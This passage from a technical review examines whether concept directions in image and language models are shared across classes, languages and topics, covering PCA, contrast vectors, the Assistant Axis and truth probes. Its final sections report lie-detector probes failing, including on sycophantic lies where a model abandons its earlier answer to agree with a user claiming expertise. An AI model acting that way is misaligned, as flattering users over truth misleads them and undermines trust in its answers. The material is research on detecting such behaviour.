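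A concept's position in the example images also biases the vector when it covers the whole grid of a convolutional layer. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a dataset they generated of simple objects with controlled colours, shapes, textures and positions. When stripes appeared only on the left of the example images, the vector's large entries were also on the left. In the melanoma network, the vector for dark image borders was concentrated at the top of the grid, which suggested that most of the example borders were there. Randomly flipping the example images made the vector more accurate, although it stayed fairly concentrated in one place.

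### Concepts that occur together

If two concepts often occur together, each one's difference of means includes part of the other. Suppose beards and neckties each appear in half the pictures, and their presence has a correlation of ρ. If their true directions are a and b, the estimates settle at a + ρb and b + ρa. When a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the estimates is

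2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

so a correlation of 0.5 is enough to give perpendicular concepts a cosine of 0.8.

Nicolson and colleagues varied such a correlation in Elements. When all colours and shapes were combined equally often, the cosine between the vectors for red and triangle was not positive. When triangles were the only red shapes, it was slightly positive, and when red and triangle occurred only together, the two vectors were almost the same. In the second case, red also got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". The network probably didn't use red for this class, since it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, whatever their colour.

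Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied the problem in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often occur together there because both are common in pictures of men, and their vectors are similar. The proposed remedy is to fit all the vectors jointly and minimise

L + α · |CCᵀ − I|²

where L is the usual loss for a difference of means, the rows of C are the concept vectors, I is the identity matrix and |·|² adds up the squared entries. The second term penalises cosines that differ from zero, and α sets how heavily.

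The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, while the average AUROC fell only slightly. AUROC fell most for "Young", rose for "Pale Skin", and hardly changed for "Black Hair". When α was very large, the average AUROC dropped sharply.

In an image generator, adding the original necktie vector to a face also added a moustache and glasses, while the perpendicular version added mainly the necktie. Erogullari and colleagues also put timestamps on 40% of the blond faces and 0.5% of the others. They then added a white box to about half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the original timestamp vector from the network's activations improved accuracy a little on images with timestamps but clearly lowered it on clean ones. Removing the perpendicular vector instead gave good accuracy on both.

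A lower AUROC does not necessarily mean the vector is worse, because the test images have the same correlations as the training images. A beard vector that no longer depends on neckties should score lower on such images, even though it represents beards better. AUROC on images without the correlation would be more informative.

The main weakness of this method is that it assumes the true directions are perpendicular. Smiling and having an open mouth, for example, may well share part of their representation. If two concepts have a true cosine of 0.5, making them perpendicular moves each by about 15 degrees when they move equally. When the data contain all four combinations of necktie and beard, it is safer to compute the necktie difference separately for faces with and without beards and then average the two, as with the classes above. This removes the effect of beards without assuming anything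 about the angle between the directions.

### Does a pooled direction describe its parts?

Even without such biases, a direction fitted to pooled examples may be an average that describes none of the groups within them. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) tested this in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*. Google's AlphaEarth model describes each location on Earth by a vector of 64 numbers computed from satellite data. Using 12.1 million of these vectors from the United States, the researchers fitted ridge regressions for properties such as rainfall at three scales: the whole country, five regions, and the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 locations.

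The national directions predicted well, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.84 for rainfall and 0.98 for elevation. But they had little in common with the local ones:

| Property | Cosine between local and national directions |
|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0.14 |
| Temperature | 0.21 |
| Vegetation | 0.28 |
| Elevation | 0.36 |
| Random directions | 0.10 |

This is the right comparison to make, but the low cosines have several possible causes. A local fit estimates 64 weights from 100 points, so it must be noisy, and the study does not report how closely repeated local fits agree. Random error alone would explain the cosines if that agreement were about 0.02 for rainfall and 0.13 for elevation (the squares of the observed cosines). The high median R² of the local rainfall fits, 0.93, does not rule this out, because an unpenalized regression with 64 predictors and 100 points would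 reach about 0.65 on pure noise if R² were measured on the same points.

A related result suggests that noise is only part of the explanation. Rahman and colleagues also compared the first principal component of each neighbourhood with that of the whole country. As the neighbourhoods grew from 20 to 2,000 points, the average cosine between the two rose only from 0.15 to 0.21. Sampling error should fall a lot over that range, so the local components probably do differ from the national one.

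The researchers offer two interpretations. Either the feature space is curved, so the direction for rainfall changes from place to place, or rainfall correlates with different things in different places, such as altitude in one and distance from the coast in another. In the second case, the local regressions pick up these correlations, the same bias as with beards and neckties. Ridge regression is also a filter, so its direction depends on the local noise. This would help explain why moving a vector along the regression direction changed the property of the nearest real location by only 0.007 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.073 for a local principal component.

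### Sampling designs

Balanced subsampling keeps equal numbers of examples with and without the concept in every class. It protects any method, including classifiers and centroid PCA, from unequal frequencies, but it can discard a lot of data. In the unequal toy example, it would keep only 10 night and 10 day pictures of each class, or 60 of the original 300. Repeat agreement in 800 dimensions would be 0.23, compared with 0.41 for averaging the class differences over all the pictures. Subsampling makes most sense if examples are plentiful or the method can't handle classes separately.

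Balancing can also help with confounders other than class. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its training data so that a probe can't predict correctness from the answer alone. When trained on one set of trivia questions, these probes beat conventional ones in five of six tests on other datasets. They were also nonlinear, so balancing may not explain all of the improvement.

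Taking the difference between matched examples, such as the same street photographed by day and by night, removes everything the two share, including the class and the background. It can't remove anything that always changes with the concept. If the street lamps are on in every night picture, each difference contains both night and lamps, and more such pairs won't separate them. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, work out when pairs that differ in several unknown concepts are enough to recover the individual concepts. Their method describes each difference with as few concept changes as possible. For each concept, it needs pairs in which that concept stays fixed, and every other concept must change in at least some of those pairs. This condition can hold even if all but one of the concepts change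 in every pair, but it fails if two concepts always change together.

Resampling whole classes, not only examples, shows how much a direction depends on the choice of classes. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, suppose there were unlimited pictures of three classes. Resampling the pictures would give a repeat agreement of 1, but a new set of three classes would give a direction with a cosine of only 0.84 to the first. To estimate this variation from one dataset, one can draw classes with replacement and refit the direction. This works poorly with very few classes. With three, only 22% of the draws contain all of them, and the procedure understates the variance of an average by about a third.

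Leaving out one class at a time is more practical when there are few classes, and it shows which class has the most influence. In the unequal example, the pooled difference of means is 58 degrees from the night-time axis with all three classes. Leaving out either cats or cars reduces the angle to 36 degrees, and leaving out dogs increases it to 67. The average of the class differences stays on the axis each time.

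These checks do not reveal a confounder that accompanies the concept in every class. If night pictures of cats, dogs and cars all contain street lamps, the direction will be stable no matter which class is left out. The remedy is to find or make examples that contain either the concept or the suspected confounder but not both, such as night pictures without lamps and day pictures with them.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for linear probes that are supposed to detect false statements by language models. In one test, the model had to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer broke this instruction ("(13)" for 7 + 6) and the wrong one followed it ("[11]"), so a probe that tracked obedience instead of truth would get the order backwards. Two other tests set truth against how likely the model was to produce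 the answer, and against the beliefs of a character it was playing. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with the instructions, passed all three.

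## What has been found in image models?

Image models share some directions across classes, mainly for simple changes such as zoom, position and colour. The extent of this sharing is less clear, because many studies only illustrate it with selected pictures. Studies that measured transfer found it was partial. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 vision models and found that a direction from one group of images fitted another group better than chance only about half the time. In a test of an image generator, people recognised a concept 66% of the time in the class that supplied its direction and 39% of the time in other classes, compared with 25% for guessing.

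### Separating viewpoint from style

In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) rendered their own matched images from 3D models of five kinds of object, including 1,261 chairs and 485 cars. Besides the 3D model, they varied one factor at a time, such as rotation (36 values), position (36) or size (40). They ran the images through three convolutional networks: AlexNet and a VGG network, which other researchers had trained to recognise objects, and Places, which has AlexNet's architecture but was trained on scenes.

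Let h(s, t) be the activation for chair s at rotation t, minus the overall mean. The average over all chairs at one rotation is the viewpoint part v(t), and the average over all rotations of one chair is the style part m(s). Whatever these two parts leave over is the residual r(s, t):

h(s, t) = m(s) + v(t) + r(s, t)

Every chair appears at every rotation, so the three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total. PCA on the v(t) alone describes how activations change as a chair rotates. PCA on the raw activations was hard to interpret because it mixed viewpoint with style.

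The table gives each part's share of the variance, averaged over the five kinds of object and over rotation, position and size. Pool5 is the last layer of the convolutional part of the network, and fc7 comes two layers later.

| | Viewpoint | Style | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pool5 | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| AlexNet, fc7 | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |
| Places, pool5 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 46.8% |
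| Places, fc7 | 17.8% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| VGG, pool5 | 21.2% | 26.4% | 52.4% |
| VGG, fc7 | 12.3% | 56.2% | 31.5% |

The share of variance due to viewpoint falls with depth, as expected in networks that have to recognise a chair from any side. The training task matters too. In a separate experiment, background colour accounted for 35% of the variance at fc7 in Places but only 14% in AlexNet and VGG, probably because the background is more useful for recognising scenes than objects.

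Aubry and Russell conclude from the shrinking residual that style and viewpoint are easier to separate in deeper layers. But the numbers look different if we treat each 3D model as a class. Class-centring removes m(s) and leaves v(t), the shift that all chairs have in common, plus r(s, t), which differs from chair to chair. The shared fraction is therefore

viewpoint / (viewpoint + residual)

Only about a third of the variation is common to all objects of a kind. This shared fraction is 37% at pool5 and 31% at fc7 in AlexNet, 36% and 35% in Places, and 29% and 28% in VGG, so it does not grow with depth. The residual shrinks mostly because style takes up more of the total. For object colour, the shared fraction at fc7 is higher, at 51% to 58%.

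These fractions understate how often objects share a direction, because the residual also includes differences in strength. If night shifts cats by 2 units, dogs by 4 and cars by 6 along the same axis, the shared fraction is 86% even though the direction is identical.

Aubry and Russell ran PCA separately for each kind of object, so the study measured sharing among chairs and among cars, but not between chairs and cars. Their plots suggest that the results differed between the two. At pool5, left-facing and right-facing cars were close together, while left-facing and right-facing chairs were far apart.

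The results carried over to photographs to some extent. When Aubry and Russell matched photographs of chairs to the most similar renderings, the rendering's orientation was within 20 degrees of the chair's for 60% of photographs using pool5 and 26% using fc7, which agrees with the fall in viewpoint's share of the variance. They repeated the variance analysis on photographs of eight kinds of object, ten of each. The shared fraction for rotation in AlexNet was 42% at fc7. Averaging over ten objects keeps about a tenth of any unshared variance, so this fraction would be about 10% even without sharing.

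### Directions in image generators

Five years later, researchers applied PCA to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which were then the leading image generators. A GAN turns a random vector z into a picture, and the GAN called BigGAN also takes a class, such as "husky". Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, wanted directions that a user could control with sliders. Their procedure for BigGAN was:

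1. Fix the class and draw a million random vectors z.
2. Record the activations at the generator's first linear layer.
3. Run PCA on them, and let x be the position of each sample along a component.
4. With a fresh set of random vectors, find the input direction u that minimises the sum of |u·x − z|².
5. Add multiples of u to the input of a picture and see what changes.

They report that the components for different classes were identical in the cases they tested. When they applied components computed from huskies to other classes, one moved the object and another zoomed in or out in every class they tried. Later components could have different effects in different classes. For example, a direction that made pictures bluer might produce winter in some classes and night in others.

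The identical components are less informative than they seem, because they follow from the choice of layer. In a linear layer, the activation is

y = Wz + b(c)

where W is a matrix of weights and the class c affects only the constant b(c). A constant doesn't change the covariance, and z varies equally in all directions, so the covariance is proportional to WWᵀ for every class. PCA would return the same components even if the later layers used them quite differently in each class.

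The million samples therefore only approximate what can be computed exactly from the weights. In *GAN "Steerability" Without Optimization*, Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020) computed their directions from a singular value decomposition of the weights. This took a third of a second, compared with 14 hours when they ran the GANSpace procedure on the same model.

GANSpace uses only example pictures to show whether the same step has the same visible effect in every class. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also show many examples, but they state that they left out directions whose effects differ between classes, such as one that changes day to night in one class and the background in another. Their pictures therefore can't show how common shared directions are.

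They did measure zoom and shift, using directions they derived from the weights without PCA. They used an object detector to check the size and position of objects in pictures from 100 randomly chosen classes. The directions had the intended effects overall, but the published distributions pool the classes, so failures in a few classes could go unnoticed.

Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, later applied directions found in one breed of dog to another. They fitted a chain of points through a generator's activations. Each link is a candidate direction, which a person names by comparing the pictures at its two ends. They chose directions from golden retrievers in BigGAN for rotating, zooming in, lying down, opening the mouth and adding grass, and all five worked on a husky. This is again only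 an illustration, and an easy case, since the two breeds look alike and occur in similar photographs.

Vali and Bäckström also report a failure in a generator of animal faces. A direction for two-coloured faces worked on cats and dogs and more or less on wolves, but not on foxes, leopards, cheetahs, tigers or lions. Larger steps along the direction only made the pictures unrealistic. They attribute this to a lack of two-coloured faces of those five animals in the training data. If they are right, the failure doesn't show whether the direction is shared, because the generator may be unable to draw a two-coloured lion whichever direction is used.

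### Measuring transfer with human judges

Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, measured transfer between classes directly. They studied four classes of a BigGAN trained on scenes (cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets). They changed pictures along 1,280 directions and asked people to describe the changes. For each class, they used ridge regression to find a direction for each word, such as "snow" or "festive", so that the directions for the words in a description added up to the direction it described.

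In the test, people saw a picture and four altered versions of it, one made with the direction for a given word and three made with directions for other words. They chose the right version 66% of the time in the class that had supplied the descriptions, and 39% of the time in the other three classes. Assuming people guessed at random when they did not recognise the concept, they recognised it in about 55% of trials within a class and 19% across classes. Schwettmann and colleagues write that people recognised the concept "a majority of the time" across classes, which does not match their figure of 39%.

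Both tests used the same directions, so noise in estimating them can't explain the drop. Some of the drop comes from concepts that make no sense in the new class, such as kitchen appliances at a lake. Transfer was best for words that people had used to describe both classes, and every participant recognised one of the concepts. Other concepts failed to transfer even though the word applied to both classes, so classes that shared a word for a concept did not always share a direction for it.

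These directions came from labels, not PCA, so the study has no score for PCA. It does show why a few successful pictures are weak evidence, because with an average of 39%, it would be easy to find many examples that work.

### Do concepts need more than one direction?

All these studies look for single directions, but a concept may need several. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, argue that concepts are too diverse for one direction each. For example, shirts can have many colours.

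Their method takes the activation at each position of a convolutional layer's grid and writes it as a weighted sum of as few other activations as possible. Those others tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspace as the original activation, so clustering activations by these weights separates the subspaces. PCA within each cluster then gives a basis for that cluster's concept.

The researchers compared subspace clustering with ordinary PCA in the network VGG16. For golden retrievers, PCA gave fairly coherent concepts but split the nose into two directions. For basketball, a class with much more varied pictures, PCA missed the ball and mixed up other parts of the scene, while subspace clustering found shirts, heads, the ball and the floor or wall of the gym. PCA also gave more consistent concepts for grey parrots and elephants than for mobile homes and locomotives. The researchers judged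 all of these results by looking at pictures.

Splitting the nose across two components can be correct if noses vary along two directions, because the components can span exactly the right plane. The mistake is to treat each component as a separate concept. When Vielhaben and colleagues reduced each of their subspaces to its first principal component, the results still had some value as concepts. This suggests that part of the improvement came from clustering the activations before PCA, not only from the extra dimensions.

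The same study did measure sharing between classes. The researchers extracted four concepts from each of four vehicle classes (beach wagons, pickups, tow trucks and trailer trucks) and four more from all the vehicles together. They compared the subspaces by the Grassmann distance

√(θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

where the θs are the principal angles. Wheel subspaces from different classes were close to one another, as were background subspaces, while the two groups were far apart. Wheel subspaces from one class also picked out wheels in pictures of the others.

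This is better evidence than pictures alone, but the researchers chose four similar classes by hand and named the concepts by eye. The distance also grows with the number of angles, so distances between larger subspaces cannot be compared directly with those between smaller ones.

Vielhaben and colleagues also compared male and female faces. They fitted a nose subspace to male faces, then computed the angle between each face's closest activation and that subspace, relative to a threshold for detecting the concept. The average was 0.99 for men and 1.05 for women, which they take as a sign that the concept is specific to men. However, the difference is small, and most of the nose subspace could still be shared.

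### Fewer concepts, more dimensions

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), the same three researchers measured how well such subspaces account for a network's decisions. In many networks, the score for a class is a weight vector w multiplied by the final activation, plus a constant. They define the completeness of a set of concepts as

1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to all the concepts. A completeness of 1 means the concepts contain everything that affects the class score.

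For ten image classes in a ResNet50, reaching a completeness of 0.5 took 4.8 subspaces on average, compared with 146.7 single directions from PCA. But the subspaces averaged 44.2 dimensions each, or about 212 in total, so PCA needed about 30 times as many concepts but fewer dimensions. Both did much better than chance, since 212 random dimensions of this 2,048-dimensional layer would have a completeness of about 0.1.

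The second test covered the image regions belonging to each concept, one concept after another, and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. With PCA, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, so the remaining components added little. The same happened when the researchers rotated their own subspaces to be perpendicular to one another. With the original subspaces, accuracy kept falling as they covered more concepts. This suggests that PCA's perpendicular components are a cause of the problem, since the rotated subspaces had as many dimensions as the original ones.

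These measurements concern concepts within a class, so they don't show that classes share the subspaces. Sharing is also harder to demonstrate when the subspaces are large, since even two random 44-dimensional subspaces of this layer have a largest cosine of about 0.29.

### Why N colours and N shapes leave 2N − 2 components

The number of dimensions has a simple upper limit when two concepts combine additively. Suppose each picture shows one object, in one of N colours and one of N shapes, and all combinations are equally common. If the effects of colour and shape add up, the mean activation for colour i and shape j is

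μ + c(i) + s(j)

where μ is the overall mean, and the colour vectors c(i) and the shape vectors s(j) each sum to zero. The last colour vector is then minus the sum of the others, so the N colour vectors span at most N − 1 dimensions. The same is true of the shapes. PCA on the means of all N² combinations therefore finds at most 2N − 2 components with any variance.

Six colours and six shapes give 10 components. If the effects of colour and shape were not additive, the 36 means could span 35 dimensions after centring, and the 25 extra dimensions would describe effects specific to particular combinations, such as red triangles.

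This suggests a way to regularise probes for colour and shape in vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. One computes the first 2N − 2 components from the training combinations and fits the probe using only those components. If the additive model is roughly right, the probe can't rely much on peculiarities of the training combinations, so it should generalise better to unseen ones. Showing that colour directions are the same for every shape also requires measuring how much variance the discarded dimensions contain and testing the probe on held-out combinations, because the projection alone doesn't establish this.

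The additive model can be a poor approximation. Aubry and Russell varied the colour of a square and of its background, and the additive model left a residual of 36% of the variance at fc7 in Places, 41% in AlexNet and 43% in VGG. The additive parts needed fewer dimensions than the number of colours would suggest, because similar colours have similar vectors. Between 11 and 16 dimensions captured 95% of the variance for each of the two colours, while the residual needed 216 to 315.

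Even a perfectly additive model loses information when a picture contains several objects. If the objects' contributions add up, a red square with a blue circle gives the same activation as a blue square with a red circle, so a probe could detect both colours and both shapes but not which colour belongs to which shape. In real models, information about position or particular combinations may resolve the ambiguity, but a probe limited to the 2N − 2 components could miss that information.

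### A larger collection of models

Most of the studies above examined only a few networks. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) provides activations from 1,697 pretrained vision models on eight standard image datasets, recorded just before each model's final classification stage. Each image has the same identifier in every model's data, so researchers can repeat an analysis on the same images across many architectures.

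Their own maps of how concepts are organised come mainly from one example model with 2,048 dimensions. They made the maps with UMAP, which reduces activations to a few dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. One axis separated cats and their relatives from dogs and bears, and another separated dogs from bears. Among aquatic mammals, one axis separated whales and dolphins from animals with fur. Flowers from two different datasets also lay close together in a similar map.

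These maps show that the model groups related classes, but they do not measure shared concept directions. UMAP is nonlinear, so a straight line along one of its axes generally corresponds to a curve in feature space. The axes also separate classes, whereas a shared direction must track the same change within several classes.

The same caution applies to any grouping of animals apart from vehicles. Vali and Bäckström's chain through a generator of small images placed most animals next to one another and vehicles next to one another, but this mostly reflects where the classes lie. Running PCA within each class and comparing the subspaces would test whether animals also vary in similar ways. Greater overlap among animals than between animals and vehicles would be evidence that they do, though backgrounds or camera angles could produce that overlap as easily as anything about animals.

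SEMASIA contains the data for a more specific test because it includes CelebA, a dataset of photographs labeled for 40 attributes. For each of the 1,697 models, researchers could estimate one direction for smiling in younger faces and another in older faces, then correct the cosine between them for noise. They could then see how the corrected cosine varies with the models' architecture and training.

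## What has been found in language models?

In language models, some broad concept directions are shared across contexts, but usually only in part. The direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the characters it can play has a cosine similarity of 0.91 between English and Spanish, but 0.38 between English and Swahili. A direction for truth carries over between many topics, but can reverse on negated sentences and fail on lies that a model tells to please its user.

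### The Assistant Axis

Chatbots normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can also play a pirate or a judge. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped such characters in three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used centroid PCA, with each role as a class:

1. With the help of another language model, they drew up 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and five instructions for playing each one.
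2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. A separate model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all.
4. They averaged the middle-layer activations over the responses, separately for full and partial role-play, and kept every group with at least ten responses. This gave 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.
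5. They subtracted the mean role vector and ran PCA.

Because every role answered the same questions, differences in topic mostly cancel between the role vectors.

Four components explained 70% of the variance between role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. On ordinary chat messages, the role components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in the models' responses. Most of the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

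In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or bohemian characters, such as bards, to roles such as evaluator and reviewer. The default Assistant, which Lu and colleagues had left out of the PCA, lay close to the evaluators. On a scale where the lowest role is 0 and the highest is 1, the Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end on the first component and 0.27 to 0.50 from it on the next nine.

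We can't compute a cosine between directions in two different models, because their feature spaces have different axes. Lu and colleagues instead computed the cosine of each role vector with a component, then correlated these values between models:

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | close to 0 |

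The first component is therefore very similar in the three models, but the later ones differ. Some of that difference could come from rotation among components with similar variances. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the first few components in each model would show how much.

The choice of roles may also have favoured an Assistant-like first component. Many roles contributed two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", which differ mainly in how far the model still identifies as an AI. This adds variance along a direction like the one PCA found. A second analysis avoids this problem by using 240 character traits. Each trait contributed one vector, the difference of means between responses that showed the trait and responses that avoided it. The first component ran from traits like conscientious to ones like impulsive, and correlated above 0.81 between all pairs of models.

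Lu and colleagues also ran the Gemma chat model's responses through the base model, the version before training as an assistant. The base model's first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. This suggests that the base model already distinguishes these personas in text it is given, but not that it would produce them itself.

### Why the researchers prefer a contrast vector

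For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a more direct estimate, which they named the Assistant Axis. It is the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the role vectors from full role-play. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, and above 0.60 at every layer.

A cosine of 0.71 is far above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, so half the squared length of the contrast vector lies outside the first component. The two directions can differ even with unlimited data, because PCA on roles detects only differences between roles. For example, the default Assistant might be 3 units from the average role on the axis along which roles vary most, and also 3 units away on a second axis, along which all roles shift equally, perhaps because they all speak as a character. PCA would return only the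 first axis, but the contrast vector would be (3, 3), so their cosine would be 0.71.

Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector because it is defined by labels, so it works even if similarity to the Assistant is not the largest source of variance in a model. It apparently was not the largest in Llama 3.1 70B, where the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from others and the default activation did not lie at one end. Steering that model along the component gave ambiguous results.

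The contrast vector still misses part of what makes up the Assistant, because a model playing a role keeps some of it, and the difference between Assistant and role-play leaves out whatever the two share. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, mainly in Gemma 3 4B, to compare the default Assistant with four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories that the model wrote. At an early, a middle and a late layer, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. The evidence about the Assistant's core is thin, though, since only 8, 5 and 2 of the features that survived filtering induced Assistant-like behaviour.

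### The same axis in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested whether languages share the Assistant Axis. They translated 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions into 30 languages and computed a separate contrast vector for each language in Qwen 3 32B, using only the responses with full role-play.

The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two independent English runs agreed at 0.969, and two Swahili runs at 0.886. With the earlier noise correction, the estimate of the true cosine is

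0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

Sampling error therefore explains almost none of the gap. If the true axes were identical, the Swahili repeat agreement would have to be as low as about 0.15 to produce the observed cosine of 0.378. The reduced set of prompts doesn't explain the gap either, at least in English, where the axis from 30 roles and 50 questions had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one.

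However, repeating the runs can't reveal an error that occurs in all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, and no human checked the translations. A poor Swahili translation would affect every Swahili run in the same way.

Agreement with English was higher for languages with more text on the web, measured by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive (rank correlation 0.77). The same trend appeared in Gemma 2 27B (0.83) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.48). It also persisted when Yoo and colleagues kept all responses, not just those the judge rated as full role-play. This check is important because 82% of responses passed the judge in languages with plenty of web text, but only 38% did in languages with little.

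Tokenisation explains part of the trend. Models split text into tokens, and they use more tokens per character for languages that are rare in their training data. The number of tokens per character correlated with agreement even more strongly (−0.88) than the share of web pages did. When Yoo and colleagues included both in one regression, each remained significant, with standardised coefficients of −0.43 for tokens per character and 0.49 for the share of web pages.

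The amount of sharing also depends on what the Assistant is compared with. In a second analysis, Yoo and colleagues contrasted it with just five roles from the far end of the axis. They call the result a persona vector:

| Languages, by share of web pages | Assistant Axis, compared with English | Persona vector, compared with English | The two vectors within one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
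| 0.1% to 1% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Under 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The languages rank in the same order, but they agree more closely on the persona vector. The last column shows that changing the contrast within one language moves the direction about as much as changing the language does. A cosine between languages therefore applies only to the contrast used, and "the assistant direction" is too vague a name for the direction being compared.

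English may also be a poor reference point. The directions for the 29 languages other than English and Chinese had an average cosine of 0.785 with one another but only about 0.75 with the English direction. A direction averaged over 28 of them would have a cosine of about 0.88 with the remaining one. This pattern resembles the overlapping directions described at the start. The 29 languages may be closer to one another partly because all their prompts are translations.

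Chinese is an exception despite having plenty of web text. Its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one and an average of 0.51 with the other 29. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because the Chinese axis was the longest (28.3 units, compared with 23.2 for English), and the same amount of noise has less effect on the direction of a longer difference of means. Yoo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the Chinese Assistant may include a rule-following component, because Qwen models decline some political questions in Chinese.

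Directions that differ this much can still have similar meanings. To interpret each axis, Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. The best-matching label for the Assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages and a similar plural noun in four more, with Chinese the only exception. A shared label is weaker evidence than a shared direction, because the Swahili axis also has a matching label.

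### Does a truth direction carry across topics?

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a single direction separated true from false statements in Llama 2 models and transferred between topics. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann objected that such probes fail on negated statements. For example, a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" could get sentences like "Paris is not in France" wrong.

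The probes in the original result might have relied on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this by training a classifier on the words alone and testing it on the same transfers. In one transfer, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on plain and negated statements about cities, then tested them on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. The probes were 96% accurate in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The word-based classifier was 50% accurate, which is chance, so wording can't explain that transfer.

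When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on "smaller than" statements, accuracy was 7% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. A classifier based on wording got 0%, presumably because it had learned that a statement is true if the first number is larger, which gives the wrong answer for every "smaller than" statement. The 7% accuracy suggests that the smaller model's probe had learned much the same rule.

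Negation can reverse a truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained a probe at each layer to tell true simple statements from false ones, then tested it on their negations. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on statements like those in their training set. But at layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones. The probes in the middle layers generalised well to negations.

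A simple model accounts for both results. Let t be the shift from false to true that is the same in every sentence, and p a shift that changes sign when the sentence is negated. An early layer might represent whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, for example, before the model has combined this with the word "not". The differences of means are then

plain statements: t + p
negated statements: t − p

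If t and p are perpendicular, the formula for regular and irregular blood vessels also applies here, so the cosine between the two differences is negative when p is longer than t and positive when t is longer. Averaging the two differences leaves t, which would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probe worked so well after training on both forms. Bürger and colleagues proposed a two-dimensional structure of this kind in 2024.

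The size of t may depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which compares Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, argues that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. The rise from 7% to 55% on "smaller than" fits this view, although 55% is close to chance.

*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements transferred quite well to short conversations that ended in a lie, but less well when the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation improved the transfer considerably. The phrase probably makes the model represent the earlier lie at the end of the text, so both formats could share a direction that is readable at different positions.

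### Several kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. For each type, they trained a logistic regression probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe also worked well on the other four types.

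The probes failed on two other datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One contained sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. For the other, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and labelled true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. A probe for factual truth should fail on that dataset because its labels are reversed. The failure on sycophancy is more informative because the model did contradict its earlier answer.

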